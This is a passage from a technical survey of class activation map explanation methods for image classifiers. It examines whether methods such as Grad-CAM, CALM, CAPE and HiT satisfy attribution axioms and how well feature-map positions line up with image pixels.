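LIFT-CAM and ShapleyCAM-H both rely on Shapley's theorem that only one rule satisfies his axioms, yet they produce different maps for the same linear head. The theorem applies once someone has chosen the players, and positions are the natural players for a map over positions.

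### Axioms in the name only

Other methods build on Integrated Gradients, which is complete because integrating a function's derivative along a path gives the difference between the function's values at the two ends. A method based on it is complete only if it preserves that calculation through to the final map.

In *IS-CAM*, Naidu, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) call their method, Integrated Score-CAM, axiomatic. The word refers to the idea's origin in Integrated Gradients. They describe sensitivity and implementation invariance when explaining that method, but prove neither for their own maps. Integrated Score-CAM builds up the masked image of Score-CAM in $N$ steps, computes the class score at each step, and uses the average score as the channel weight. It averages scores, whereas Integrated Gradients averages gradients, so the sum no longer equals a difference in output.

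The results are close to Score-CAM's. On VGG-16 and 2,000 ImageNet images, the average drop was 63.30% for Integrated Score-CAM and 66.03% for Score-CAM, but on a ResNet it was slightly worse, at 64.85% against 64.23%. (Wang and colleagues had reported 31.5% for Score-CAM on a VGG-16, also with 2,000 ImageNet images, so such figures are only comparable within a paper.)

Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, do state a completeness condition. If $I$ is a change to the input $x$, the attribution $\Phi$ must satisfy

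$$I^{\mathsf T}\Phi=f_c(x)-f_c(x-I).$$

The method draws baseline images from a dataset, picks random points between each baseline and the input, and smooths the gradients it computes there. It multiplies these gradients by the difference in activations between input and baseline. These steps follow Integrated Gradients. Then, as in Grad-CAM, the method averages the products over positions to get one weight per channel, and multiplies each channel's whole feature map by its weight.

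The condition concerns $\Phi$. Buono and colleagues don't show that it holds for the map, and in general it can't. With empty feature maps as the baseline and no smoothing, the weight in the one-channel example would be 8/4 = 2, and the map would be 6, 2, 4, 0, with a third of the total still at the bottom left. The map sums to 12 instead of 8 because the weight already contains the activations, and computing the map multiplies by them again.

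Expected Grad-CAM may still be an improvement for another reason: averaging over many baselines and noisy inputs makes gradients more stable. With VGG-16 on ImageNet, its infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the change in output when the input changes, was 4.99, compared with 8.12 for Grad-CAM and 7.88 for XGrad-CAM. HiResCAM came second among the ten methods with 5.73, although it uses plain gradients.

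## From feature-map positions to image pixels

The exact results so far concern positions in the feature map. To display the map over an image, software enlarges a grid of 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 values to cover 224 × 224 pixels, so that each value lands on the patch at its position. The resulting picture is faithful to the network only if each value depends on the pixels in its patch, but in most networks a value can depend on a much larger area.

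### How much of the image one position covers

The receptive field of a position is the set of pixels that can influence its value. For a 3 × 3 filter in the first layer, this is a window three pixels wide. A second such filter combines three neighbouring positions, whose windows together span five pixels. Pooling speeds up the growth, because it leaves neighbouring positions further apart in the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width for a chain of $L$ layers:

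$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i .$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the window in layer $l$, and the stride $s_i$ is the number of positions the window of layer $i$ moves at each step.

VGG-16 has five stages of 3 × 3 filters with stride 1, separated by 2 × 2 pooling with stride 2. Each filter layer widens the receptive field by twice the current distance between adjacent positions, and each pooling layer widens it by that distance.

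| Stage | Filter layers | Grid | Pixels between positions | Receptive field at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 92 |
| 5 | 3 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 196 |

At the end of the last stage, a position responds to a window of 196 × 196 pixels, but the heat map shows its value over 16 × 16 pixels, an area 150 times smaller. The reach of these windows also explains the size of the blind zone in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues. The windows of the fifth row of positions extend down to pixel row 170, and the blind zone begins just below.

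Newer networks have even larger receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues list 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. With their figures for padding and spacing, the receptive field of even a corner position in ResNet-50 covers the whole image, so each of the 49 positions can in principle depend on every pixel.

The heat map can also be out of line with the centres of the windows. If all filters have odd widths and symmetric padding, the centres lie at pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on. Stretching the grid evenly puts the values in the middle of 32-pixel patches, at 15.5, 47.5 and so on, so the heat map is 15.5 pixels too far to the right and too low.

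### An exact account of the wrong pixels

A tiny network shows what can go wrong. Its input is a single row of four pixels, $x_1$ to $x_4$. Its only filter has the weights 0, 0, 1, so each position copies the pixel to its right, and the feature map is $x_2, x_3, x_4, 0$. The head adds up the four values.

For the image 0, 5, 0, 0, the feature map is 5, 0, 0, 0 and the logit is 5. The class activation map assigns all 5 to the first position. This is a perfect account of the positions, since the values add up to the logit and deleting the first position lowers it by 5. When the map is laid over the image, however, it highlights pixel 1, which the network never uses, and leaves out pixel 2, which produced the entire logit. The feature map has as many positions as the image has pixels, so low resolution doesn't explain the error.

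To turn contributions $c_j$ of positions into attributions $a_i$ of pixels, someone has to decide which share $s_{ij}$ of each contribution goes to which pixel:

$$a_i=\sum_j s_{ij}\,c_j,\qquad \sum_i s_{ij}=1 .$$

The total stays the same whatever the shares are, but the dummy axiom and the strict form of sensitivity depend on getting the shares right. The class activation map contains no information about the shares. Enlarging the map in the ordinary way means assuming that each position's share belongs to its own patch and perhaps to neighbouring patches.

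Even completeness doesn't fully carry over to pixels. The contributions add up to the difference between the image's logit and the logit for all-zero feature maps, but a baseline for pixels has to be an image. Because earlier layers have biases, a black image may produce feature maps that are far from zero, and perhaps no image produces all-zero ones.

### How local deep features are

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the enlargement step theoretically unjustified but says the maps still do fairly well in tests of faithfulness. It attributes their success to translation equivariance: when the content of an image shifts, the feature map shifts with it, so each receptive field moves along with its position. This is true, but equivariance alone does not guarantee that positions in the map line up with the right pixels. A filter that copies the pixel to the right is also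 equivariant, and its map is off by one pixel everywhere.

The book's argument about training is stronger. It suggests that researchers' trust in the spatial match may come from segmentation networks such as DeepLab, which assign a class to every pixel. Training compares their output at each position with the correct label there, which pushes every position to describe its own surroundings. A classifier's loss compares only the pooled result with the label, so it doesn't depend on where in the grid the evidence ends up.

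The book also reports that CAMs from DeepLab show a checkerboard pattern even when the picture contains only one object. DeepLab's filters have gaps between their weights, which give the receptive field the same pattern.

On average, though, a position depends most on the pixels near the center of its receptive field. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found this in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, where they measured each pixel's influence by the derivative of the position's value with respect to that pixel. Central pixels have more influence because more paths lead from them to the position. With three layers of filters of width 3, the seven pixels in the receptive field have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. With more layers, the counts approach a bell curve. After $n$ such layers, the receptive field is $2n+1$ pixels wide, but if all weights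 are equal, the standard deviation of the curve is only $\sqrt{2n/3}$.

In a ResNet that Luo and colleagues trained to segment street scenes, the receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the region with a noticeable influence was only about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards. Positions in this network's feature map are 16 pixels apart, so the influential region after training was still more than nine times as wide as that spacing.

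*Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) also found evidence of locality. It replaced each small patch of an image with an average of the patches whose deep features were most similar, taking every patch from the centre of its receptive field. Positions with similar features tended to have similar colours at those centres in particular, so the features carried information at a finer scale than the size of their receptive fields suggests. This supports the usual way of drawing a map for a typical position in an early network, but individual positions may differ.

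In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) tested which pixels individual positions depend on. They changed an image in up to 500 small steps to push the activations of all channels at one position towards zero, and took the pixels that changed most as the source of that position's value. In a photograph of a bear, some positions of a ResNet-101 depended on a small part such as the head or an ear, and others on much of the body and the background. They also tested face-recognition networks on a profile picture. In the shallowest network, positions depended on pixels in or near their own patches, but in two deeper ones, positions in the top row depended on the middle of the face.

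Zhang and Günther conclude that the spatial assumption fails for deep networks and that CAM methods are unreliable. Their examples refute the assumption as a general rule, but they don't show how often it fails, because the paper gives no statistics over many images. The test is also indirect, since the pixels that most easily erase an activation need not be the ones that produced it.

### The choice of layer

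Suppose we add a second layer to the tiny network, with a filter whose weights are 1, 0, 0, so that each position takes the value on its left. The second feature map is then $0, x_2, x_3, x_4$. Its sum is still $x_2+x_3+x_4$, so the old and new networks give the same output for every image. But for the image 0, 5, 0, 0, the last layer's map is now 0, 5, 0, 0 instead of 5, 0, 0, 0. The new network can produce either map, depending on which layer one chooses.

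This is why Fu and colleagues count dependence on the layer against implementation invariance. A defender could reply that the axiom still holds for the head. That is a good answer as long as the map is shown on its own grid, but once it is overlaid on a photograph, people will read it as describing the photograph.

Using an earlier layer makes it easier to work out which pixels a position represents, but harder to work out how much that position contributed. Halfway through VGG-16, at the end of stage 3, the receptive field is 40 pixels wide instead of 196, so each value is much more closely linked to the pixels beneath it. However, the head is then longer and has many more ReLUs, and the products of gradient and activation no longer add up exactly to the logit.

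### Four ways to get a better picture

*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) changes only how the map is enlarged. In bilinear interpolation, the usual method, a pixel's value depends only on the nearest positions, even though more distant positions also have that pixel in their receptive fields. The paper's method computes each pixel's value from the entire grid, with weights that fall off with distance in a bell curve. This fits the average measurements better, but it assumes that every position has a receptive field of the same shape in every image, which the bear photograph contradicts.

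LayerCAM makes shallower layers usable. As Eshghi and colleagues explain, it uses the positive gradient at each position as a weight:

$$M(x,y)=\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_k\max\Bigl(0,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}\Bigr)A_k(x,y)\Bigr).$$

This preserves differences between positions but ignores channels that count against the class. If two channels both have activation 2 at some position, with gradients of 1 and −1, their contributions cancel, yet LayerCAM gives the position a value of 2. Its map is therefore incomplete even for a linear head. Dong and colleagues also note that feature maps from shallow layers contain finer information about the object but more noise.

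*FeatUp* (2024) tries to reconstruct finer feature maps. It assumes that a hidden detailed map $F$ lies behind the network's coarse one. To find it, the method runs the network $f$ on many slightly altered versions $t(x)$ of the image, which it has flipped, padded or zoomed. It then looks for the $F$ that best reproduces all the coarse outputs after the same alteration and a learned reduction $D$ to the coarse grid. Leaving out a term for uncertainty, it minimises

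$$\sum_t\bigl\lVert f(t(x))-D(t(F))\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

In one version, a filter learned from many images produces $F$ quickly. In the other, a small network learns $F$ for a single image.

The main assumption is that each coarse value is a weighted average of nearby finer values, which the network never computed. Both versions also use the photograph's colours as a guide, so a sharp outline in the map may come from an edge in the photograph rather than from the classifier. The paper describes it as a strength that *FeatUp* can attach ResNet-50's features to the right object even though the network itself doesn't locate objects precisely. This is useful for segmentation, but an explanation should show that imprecision.

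Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, propose RefineCAM, which combines the detail of a shallow layer with the class information of deeper ones. It computes a map for the chosen layer $l$ and for each deeper layer on a list, enlarges them all to the size of the image, and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

$$M^{\text{Refine}}(x,y)=\prod_{l'\ge l}M_{l'}(x,y).$$

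A pixel is bright in the product only if it is bright at every depth, which removes much of the noise in shallow maps. The method assumes that evidence stays in the same place as it passes through the network. In the tiny network with two filters, the evidence moves from 5, 0, 0, 0 to 0, 5, 0, 0, so the product of the two maps is zero everywhere. A product also has no natural unit, so its values can't meaningfully add up to the logit.

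### Are sharper maps more faithful?

*FeatUp* modestly reduced the average drop, which is the loss of class probability when the map masks the image. On 2,000 ImageNet images and the vision transformer ViT-S/16, the drop was 10.24 with bilinear enlargement, 9.83 with the fast version of *FeatUp* and 8.84 with the slow one. Feeding the network a larger image yields a finer grid without reconstruction, but raised the drop to 13.66, possibly because objects then appear at an unfamiliar scale.

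The set-up of this test weakens the result. The classifier used max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each channel, so the score depended on only one position per channel. Because the map displays whole channels, it can't divide such a score correctly among positions, however fine the grid is.

Domeniconi and colleagues evaluated RefineCAM with ARCC, a score that combines a masking test with rewards for compact and stable maps. On 1,000 ImageNet images, refinement raised the score for four of five CAM methods on each of three convolutional networks (VGG11, ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-Tiny). For Grad-CAM++ on ResNet18, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.51. But they compared each refined map with a map from the shallowest layer tested, where CAM methods are known to be noisy. The results table has no scores for the usual last-layer map, so it doesn't show whether refinement improves on that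 map.

Part of the gain also comes simply from higher contrast. Multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 makes faint regions fainter, and ARCC is higher when the bright area is smaller. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried the geometric mean, which is the $N$th root of the product of $N$ maps. On 100 images, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.57 with the geometric mean and 0.63 with the product, and LayerCAM scored 0.70 and 0.74. The masking test can't be the source of these differences, because it uses only the order of the pixels from brightest to darkest, and taking a root doesn't change that order.

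Zhang and Günther's method, FAME, avoids the feature-map grid. It lowers the class logit by changing the image in small steps, then blurs the changes into a map. On 5,000 ImageNet images, Zhang and Günther removed the pixels that each method ranked highest and scored the damage to the prediction. With 10% of the pixels removed, the damage score was 0.43 for FAME and 0.27 for Grad-CAM. With 50% removed, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, at 2.26 against 2.17. FAME seems better at finding the few most sensitive pixels, which its procedure targets.

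Finer detail helped in some masking tests, but usually by a modest amount or against a weak baseline. The evidence above does not establish that sharper maps are generally more faithful. Eshghi and colleagues warn that a sharp map can be unfaithful, and that higher resolution can amplify noise if the method identifies the class poorly.

### Patch tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a vector, called a patch token. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, ViT-S/16 produces a 14 × 14 grid of patch tokens. A CAM method can treat this grid like a feature map, with the entries of the vectors as channels. The 2026 study of diabetic retinopathy did this with DINOv2.

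The tokens start out strictly local, but every attention step mixes them. In simplified form, token $z_i$ becomes

$$z_i'=z_i+\sum_j\alpha_{ij}Vz_j ,$$

where the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ depend on the image and $V$ is a learned matrix. With ordinary attention, every token can therefore depend on the whole image after a single layer. Only the term $z_i$, which carries the old token forward, favours the original patch.

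How much local information survives depends on how much of its own content each token keeps at each layer. As a rough illustration, if each of 12 layers kept 90% of a token's content and drew the rest evenly from all 196 tokens, about 28% of the final token would still come directly from its own patch. If each layer kept only half, a patch's total share in its own token would be about 0.5%, practically the same as that of any other patch. Trained transformers don't mix so evenly, so finding where a given network lies between these cases requires measurement.

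*Trustworthy Machine Learning* doubts that a token still describes its original patch after the attention layers, and expects CAM to work poorly on transformers. Three years later, Eshghi and colleagues still list aligning tokens with pixels as an unsolved problem. They point out that convolution has locality built in, whereas attention links distant tokens, so designers must decide whether a map should be based on attention weights, gradients or some other signal.

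What a map over tokens shows depends on the classification head. If the network averages the final patch tokens and applies one linear layer, the algebra is the same as in the original CAM, and the map divides the logit exactly among the final tokens. Each value is the contribution of the token at that position, though much of the token's content may have come from elsewhere in the image.

Many transformers classify from the class token instead. The patch tokens output by the last block then don't affect the logit, so their gradients are zero and a Grad-CAM map computed from them is blank. The map has to be computed from a layer before the last attention step, and the network between that layer and the logit is not linear. Cai's maps for two Swin Transformers, which compute attention within small windows, came from such a layer and did no better than maps with random channel weights.

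RefineCAM also did badly on a transformer. On Swin-Tiny, multiplying the maps lowered ARCC for four of the five methods, from 0.28 to 0.09 for ShapleyCAM. But Score-CAM, the only one of the five that uses no gradients, improved from 0.41 to 0.50, so its deeper maps must have kept some useful spatial information. This suggests that the drops came more from unreliable gradients than from evidence moving between tokens across layers, which would keep the maps from overlapping.

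## Classifiers that produce the map as part of the prediction

The methods so far explain a classifier after its training. One can also build a classifier that must compute the map to reach its answer. Kim and colleagues did this in 2021 with class activation latent mapping (CALM), in response to the axiom violations they had found in the displayed CAM map. CALM's map always sums to the predicted probability. It is less certain that the map also shows where in the image the evidence lies, because each position can still draw on most of the image.

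### A hidden variable for the location of the cue

CALM assumes that an image $x$ of class $y$ contains a cue for recognising that class, at some position $z$ of the feature map. Nobody labels $z$, so it is a hidden variable. Two branches of the network read the last feature maps. One computes $g_{yz}=p(y\mid x,z)$, the probability of each class if the cue is at position $z$, with a softmax over the classes at every position. The other computes $h_z=p(z\mid x)$, the probability that the cue is at $z$, by producing one nonnegative number per position and dividing it by the sum of them all. The prediction is

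$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x)=\sum_z g_{yz}h_z ,$$

and the terms of this sum, $p(y,z\mid x)$, are the map for class $y$. With two positions and two classes, the calculation might look like this:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p(z\mid x)$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| $p(\text{dog}\mid x,z)$ | 0.9 | 0.3 | |
| Map for "dog" | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Map for "cat" | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

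CALM's map needs no clipping or rescaling, and its values can be compared and added across classes. CALM tends to highlight the small parts that distinguish one class from another, which is a drawback if the aim is to find whole objects. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, CALM scored 52.5% at locating birds with boxes, compared with 61.1% for CAM. When Kim and colleagues added up the maps of all 200 species, CALM's score rose to 65.4% and CAM's to 63.4%.

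### Two losses with the same gradient

Kim and colleagues trained CALM in two ways. The first minimises the negative log of the probability of the correct class $y$, summed over all possible locations (the marginal likelihood):

$$L_{\text{ML}}=-\ln\sum_z g_{yz}h_z .$$

The second uses expectation-maximisation (EM). The network first estimates where the cue was, given the correct class, and then treats this estimate $q$ as a fixed target:

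$$q_z=\frac{g_{yz}h_z}{\sum_l g_{yl}h_l},\qquad L_{\text{EM}}=-\sum_z q_z\ln(g_{yz}h_z).$$

For a picture of a dog, $q$ is 0.92 and 0.08 in the example. The loss is 0.25 for the likelihood version and 0.52 for EM. Kim and colleagues compare EM to training a segmentation network, using the network's own predictions in place of labels for each position.

They report clearly different results for the two versions, but the formulas imply identical training. For any weight $\theta$ in the network,

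$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{ML}}}{\partial\theta}=-\frac{\sum_z \partial(g_{yz}h_z)/\partial\theta}{\sum_l g_{yl}h_l}=-\sum_z q_z\frac{\partial\ln(g_{yz}h_z)}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{EM}}}{\partial\theta}.$$

The last step holds because Kim and colleagues compute $q$ from the current weights and block the gradient through it. EM would differ if $q$ came from an older copy of the weights, an option they mention but do not use. From the same starting point and with the same images, both losses should therefore produce the same network, apart from rounding. The classification accuracies (in percent) partly agree with this:

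| | CUB | OpenImages | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| CALM, EM | 71.8 | 70.1 | 70.4 |
| CALM, likelihood | 59.6 | 70.9 | 70.6 |

On OpenImages and ImageNet, the two versions are within a point of each other. The 12-point gap on CUB can't come from the losses as written, so it probably comes from the implementation or some other difference in training. The gap matters because Kim and colleagues also used CUB to test how well the maps find cues. *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* (2023) gives another reason to doubt that the likelihood loss is the cause. It compares three objectives for networks that must find the one relevant segment in a mosaic, and marginal likelihood did best.

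### The axioms hold for the terms of a sum

Kim and colleagues state that CALM satisfies completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance. Completeness holds by construction, but without a baseline. The class probabilities of any image sum to 1, so the maps of a blank image together also sum to 1, even though it contains nothing to recognise.

For sensitivity, they argue that $p(y,z\mid x)$ is positive exactly when it contributes to the sum. This is correct for the terms of the sum, but the axiom concerns how the output changes when a feature changes. Suppose deleting the activations at position 2 reduces its weight to zero. The weights must still sum to 1, so position 1 then has weight 1, and the probability of "dog" rises from 0.78 to 0.9. Position 2 had a value of +0.06 in the map, although its presence lowered the probability by 0.12. If the probability of "dog" had been 0.9 at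 both positions, deleting either would have changed nothing, yet their values in the map would have been 0.72 and 0.18, which violates the dummy axiom. CALM's values are never negative, so evidence against "dog" appears only in the map for "cat".

CALM removes one cause of the problems with implementation invariance. Adding the same number to every class score at a position no longer affects the map, because the softmax at that position cancels it. The axiom also holds for the head, apart from degenerate cases. Each branch is a single layer that processes one position at a time. If all positions have the same activations, the output is $g$ for those activations, so two heads with equal outputs must have the same $g$. When the positions have activations with different values of $g$, the output then determines the relative weights of those activations.

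The axiom fails for the whole network, as it does for Grad-CAM. An extra layer that swaps the two positions would change the map from 0.72, 0.06 to 0.06, 0.72 but leave the probability of "dog" at 0.78. Or the earlier layers could compute this probability and copy it to every position, so that $g$ is 0.78 everywhere. The map would then sum to 0.78 whatever the weights $h$ were.

CALM's architecture does not rule this out, because its positions are not local. Kim and colleagues refined the map to 28 × 28 positions by removing the stride from the last two stages of ResNet-50. Neighbouring positions are then 8 pixels apart, but each has a receptive field about 240 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel image. The notation $p(y\mid x,z)$ is accurate because it conditions on the whole image $x$, not on the patch at $z$.

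Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, prove a related result for a toy transformer. Different weights that produce identical logits can make the patch with the object score higher than the background on average, lower, or practically the same. In trained transformers, the object's patches outscored the background in 98.4% of images for ViT-B/16 and in 1.4% for DeiT-S/16, although both models classify well. The theorem shows that a correct output doesn't guarantee a sensible map, but it does not carry over directly to CALM, because CALM uses its patch scores to make the prediction and these transformers do not.

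Training the two branches together adds another risk. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that when one model selects parts of the input and another is trained alongside it to predict from the selection, the selection itself can encode the prediction. In CALM, where $h$ selects and $g$ predicts, $g$ might always predict "dog" at position 1 and "cat" at position 2, while $h$, computed from the whole image, puts its weight on whichever position has the right class. Every dog would then produce a bright spot at position 1, wherever it was in the image. The loss does not penalise this solution, so only experiments can show whether trained networks avoid it.

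### Bird parts as approximate ground truth

To test whether CALM finds the right cues, Kim and colleagues estimated where the cues are from the annotations in CUB, which describe the birds with 312 attributes, such as a black crown or a black wing, and mark the positions of body parts. For each pair of species, they listed the attributes that only one of the two has and assigned each to one of seven body parts. The fish crow and the Brandt cormorant, for example, differ in the head and the wing. Kim and colleagues turned these parts into a mask by assigning every pixel to its nearest marked part. They kept the 191 pairs that differ in at most three parts.

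For each picture, they subtracted the map for one species from the map for the other and took absolute values. Pixels with large differences should lie inside the mask. The score is the average precision: the share of selected pixels that are inside the mask, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. They computed it for each pair and took the mean over all pairs (in percent):

| Method | One part differs | Two parts | Three parts | All pairs |
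|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 12.0 | 15.1 | 17.3 | 15.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.8 | 15.5 | 18.6 | 16.5 |
| CAM | 24.1 | 28.3 | 32.2 | 29.6 |
| CALM, likelihood | 23.6 | 26.7 | 28.8 | 27.3 |
| CALM, EM | 30.4 | 33.3 | 36.3 | 34.3 |

The EM version did clearly better than CAM, and its maps would be unlikely to locate heads and wings this well if the network encoded its answers in arbitrary positions. But the axioms can't explain why it did better than CAM, because the likelihood version satisfies the same axioms, uses the same formula for its map, and did worse than CAM.

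The comparison is also somewhat unfair to CAM, because Kim and colleagues subtracted CAM maps that they had already rescaled. CALM's maps needed no such scaling, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out a possible problem with them too, because they were not normalised over $z$. If the network gives one species a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.02, the difference between their maps is almost entirely the first species' map. The book adds that this test does not evaluate soundness, or faithfulness. The mask shows the features human annotators use to tell the species apart, not the ones the network uses.

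Kim and colleagues also blurred the most highlighted pixels and measured accuracy relative to blurring the same number at random. On CUB and OpenImages, the EM version's relative accuracy was close to zero when they blurred 10% to 50% of the pixels. No other method did as well, but its lead was smaller on ImageNet. This is good evidence that CALM's maps highlight pixels that CALM relies on, but weaker evidence that they are better explanations than CAM's, because CALM is a different classifier and may depend on fewer pixels.

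### What the sum costs in accuracy

CALM's accuracy on ImageNet was about four points below that of the ordinary network. Kim and colleagues attribute this to CALM's simpler last step, which leaves more of the computation to the earlier layers. For example, suppose the scores for "dog", "cat" and "fox" are 10, 10 and 0 at position 1, and 10, 0 and 10 at position 2. Position 1 rules out "fox" and position 2 rules out "cat". An ordinary head averages the scores to 10, 5 and 5, then applies softmax, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.99. CALM applies softmax at each position before averaging, so "dog" gets 0.5 at both positions and 0.5 overall, however CALM weights the positions.

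In general, CALM can't be more confident than its most confident position. The network can avoid this limit only by combining both clues at one position in an earlier layer, which makes the positions less local. Training for accuracy therefore works against the assumption of locality that makes the map readable.

Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *CAPE*, use the same kind of sum but derive both factors from the ordinary class maps. Let $M_c(z)$ be the raw map for class $c$, including the bias, and $\bar M(z)$ its mean over all classes. The prediction is

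$$\hat p_c=\sum_z\frac{e^{M_c(z)}}{\sum_d e^{M_d(z)}}\cdot\frac{e^{\bar M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}e^{\bar M(z')}} .$$

The second factor replaces CALM's separate branch for the location. It should have very little effect in an ordinary ImageNet classifier, because each channel's weights nearly cancel over a thousand classes and $\bar M$ is almost flat. Consistent with this, CAPE's weights and uniform weights both gave 74.01% accuracy without further training.

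Training the CAPE layer directly lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 72.95%, so Chowdhury and colleagues also trained the layer to imitate an ordinary classifier. This raised the accuracy to 74.64%. With a Swin Transformer on bird images, there was practically no loss.

CAPE lowers confidence far more than accuracy. On ImageNet's validation images, average confidence was 79.7% for the ordinary classifier, 46.7% for a CAPE layer fitted to a finished network, and only 6.8% for one trained from scratch. CAPE and the ordinary classifier chose the same class for only about 88% of the images, and Chowdhury and colleagues warn against using one to explain the other. Even an exact division of CAPE's confidence does little to explain the ordinary classifier's confidence.

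An exact sum makes it possible to total the evidence over a whole dataset. Chowdhury and colleagues did this for a classifier that looks for signs of leukaemia in pictures of single white blood cells. In the version trained from scratch, 55.5% of the probability came from positions outside the cell. Those positions can also respond to the cell, because it is in the middle of the picture and a position's receptive field in the last layer of ResNet-50 is wider than the picture. The total is therefore exact for positions but may be quite wrong about how much each part of the picture contributed.

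CAPE's maps leave out features that similar classes share, such as the bodies of huskies and malamutes. As a result, their average drop on ImageNet was larger than CAM's, at 17.5% for the fitted version compared with 12.6%. A variant called μ-CAPE, which displays $M_c+\bar M$ from before the softmax, had an average drop of 12.7%, but its values no longer sum to the probability.

### Exact over which patches?

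Dividing the logit instead of the probability avoids the drawback of CALM's sum. *Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) averages each class map first and then applies softmax. For a ResNet, this is the original CAM with the steps in a different order. *Soft-CAM* adds an optional training penalty on the size of the map's values, which makes the maps sparser. The penalty should also determine the otherwise arbitrary shift, since adding the same amount to every class map changes the penalty but not the probabilities. On three medical tasks, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 changed by at most 1.2 points.

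In *SAP-ViT*, Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026) divide the logit of a vision transformer among its final patch tokens. They acknowledge that attention has mixed the patches by then, so they train a second network to estimate which input patches each final token draws on. They call the result approximate. It is also biased, because the estimate is supposed to capture information the token received from other patches, but one of the training terms rewards it for resembling the token's own patch.

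If a classifier is simple enough, its prediction can be divided exactly over the input itself. *Seeing Why* (2026) describes quantum and optical classifiers that apply a linear map to the encoded picture and then measure the outcome. The evidence of the input values adds up to the amount by which the class's probability exceeds a fixed share. However, one component of the input belongs to no pixel, and it carried a median of 3% of the total in one type of classifier and 31% in another.

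Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, keep the patches of a deep network separate. In their Hindered Transformer, or HiT, patch tokens never exchange information through attention. With $t_l$ for the class token at layer $l$ and $v_l$ for a patch token, the updates are

$$t_{l+1}=t_l+\text{attention}(t_l,\text{patches}),\qquad v_{l+1}=v_l+\text{MLP}(v_l),$$

where the MLP is a small network that processes each patch on its own. The class token only collects. Its final value is a sum of contributions from each patch at each layer, and applying the linear classifier to every contribution gives a map that sums to the logit.

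The content of each contribution is local, but its size depends on the other patches. Attention weights sum to 1, so deleting one patch changes the weights of all the others, as in CALM. HiT also spreads the biases and the class token's starting value evenly over the patches, so even an irrelevant patch gets a small share.

HiT's maps did better than Grad-CAM's on the same network. Jeanneret and colleagues started from a blank image, restored the original image's regions in the order given by each map, and averaged the class probability over the steps. On ImageNet, this average was 0.57 for HiT's maps and 0.49 for Grad-CAM's.

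HiT loses more accuracy than CALM or CAPE. It reached 75.0% on ImageNet, compared with 81.1% for DeiT-B, a standard transformer of similar size, and 83.6% for DeiT3-B, whose training procedure HiT largely follows. The 75.0% also relies on some mixing of neighbouring tokens, which two pooling steps average until each token covers 32 × 32 pixels instead of 8 × 8. Without pooling, accuracy fell to 71.5%. In a smaller model, replacing this averaging with a learned 3 × 3 convolution raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but the convolution entangles neighbouring patches, so the map no longer separates them.

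## What satisfying an axiom does and does not prove

Whether a method satisfies an axiom depends on the kind of feature and the head, but claims that a method "satisfies completeness" often leave out both. The table below lists both for the best-known methods. The output is the logit, except for CALM, which explains a probability. Sensitivity here means that a feature's attribution is non-zero exactly when setting the feature to zero changes the output. Implementation invariance refers to the head, except in the last row, where it refers to the whole network. All maps are unclipped unless marked "displayed", and the raw CAM map is divided by the number of positions.

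| Method | Head | Features | Completeness | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, raw | pooling, one linear layer | positions | kept | kept | kept |
| CAM, displayed | pooling, one linear layer | positions | broken | broken | kept |
| Grad-CAM | pooling, one linear layer | positions | kept | kept | kept |
| Grad-CAM | one linear layer, no pooling | positions | broken | broken | kept |
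| Grad-CAM++ | pooling, one linear layer | positions | broken | broken | kept |
| HiResCAM | one linear layer | positions | kept | kept | kept |
| HiResCAM | several layers | positions | broken | only for unused positions, which get 0 | kept |
| XGrad-CAM | one linear layer, no pooling | channels | kept | kept | kept |
| XGrad-CAM | one linear layer, no pooling | positions | kept | broken | kept |
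| LIFT-CAM, weights | one linear layer | channels | kept | kept | kept |
| LIFT-CAM, map | one linear layer | positions | broken | broken | kept |
| CALM | its own | positions | kept, without a baseline | broken | kept, apart from degenerate cases |
| Any of these, enlarged | any of these | pixels | broken | broken | broken |

Grad-CAM++ fails even with the simplest head. As Cai explains, it uses only positive gradients, and its shortcut for the higher-order derivatives assumes that the logit passes through an exponential function. For a head with pooling and one linear layer, the channel weight then reduces, up to a common factor, to

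$$w_k^{++}=\frac{\max(0,w_k^c)}{2+w_k^cF_k}.$$

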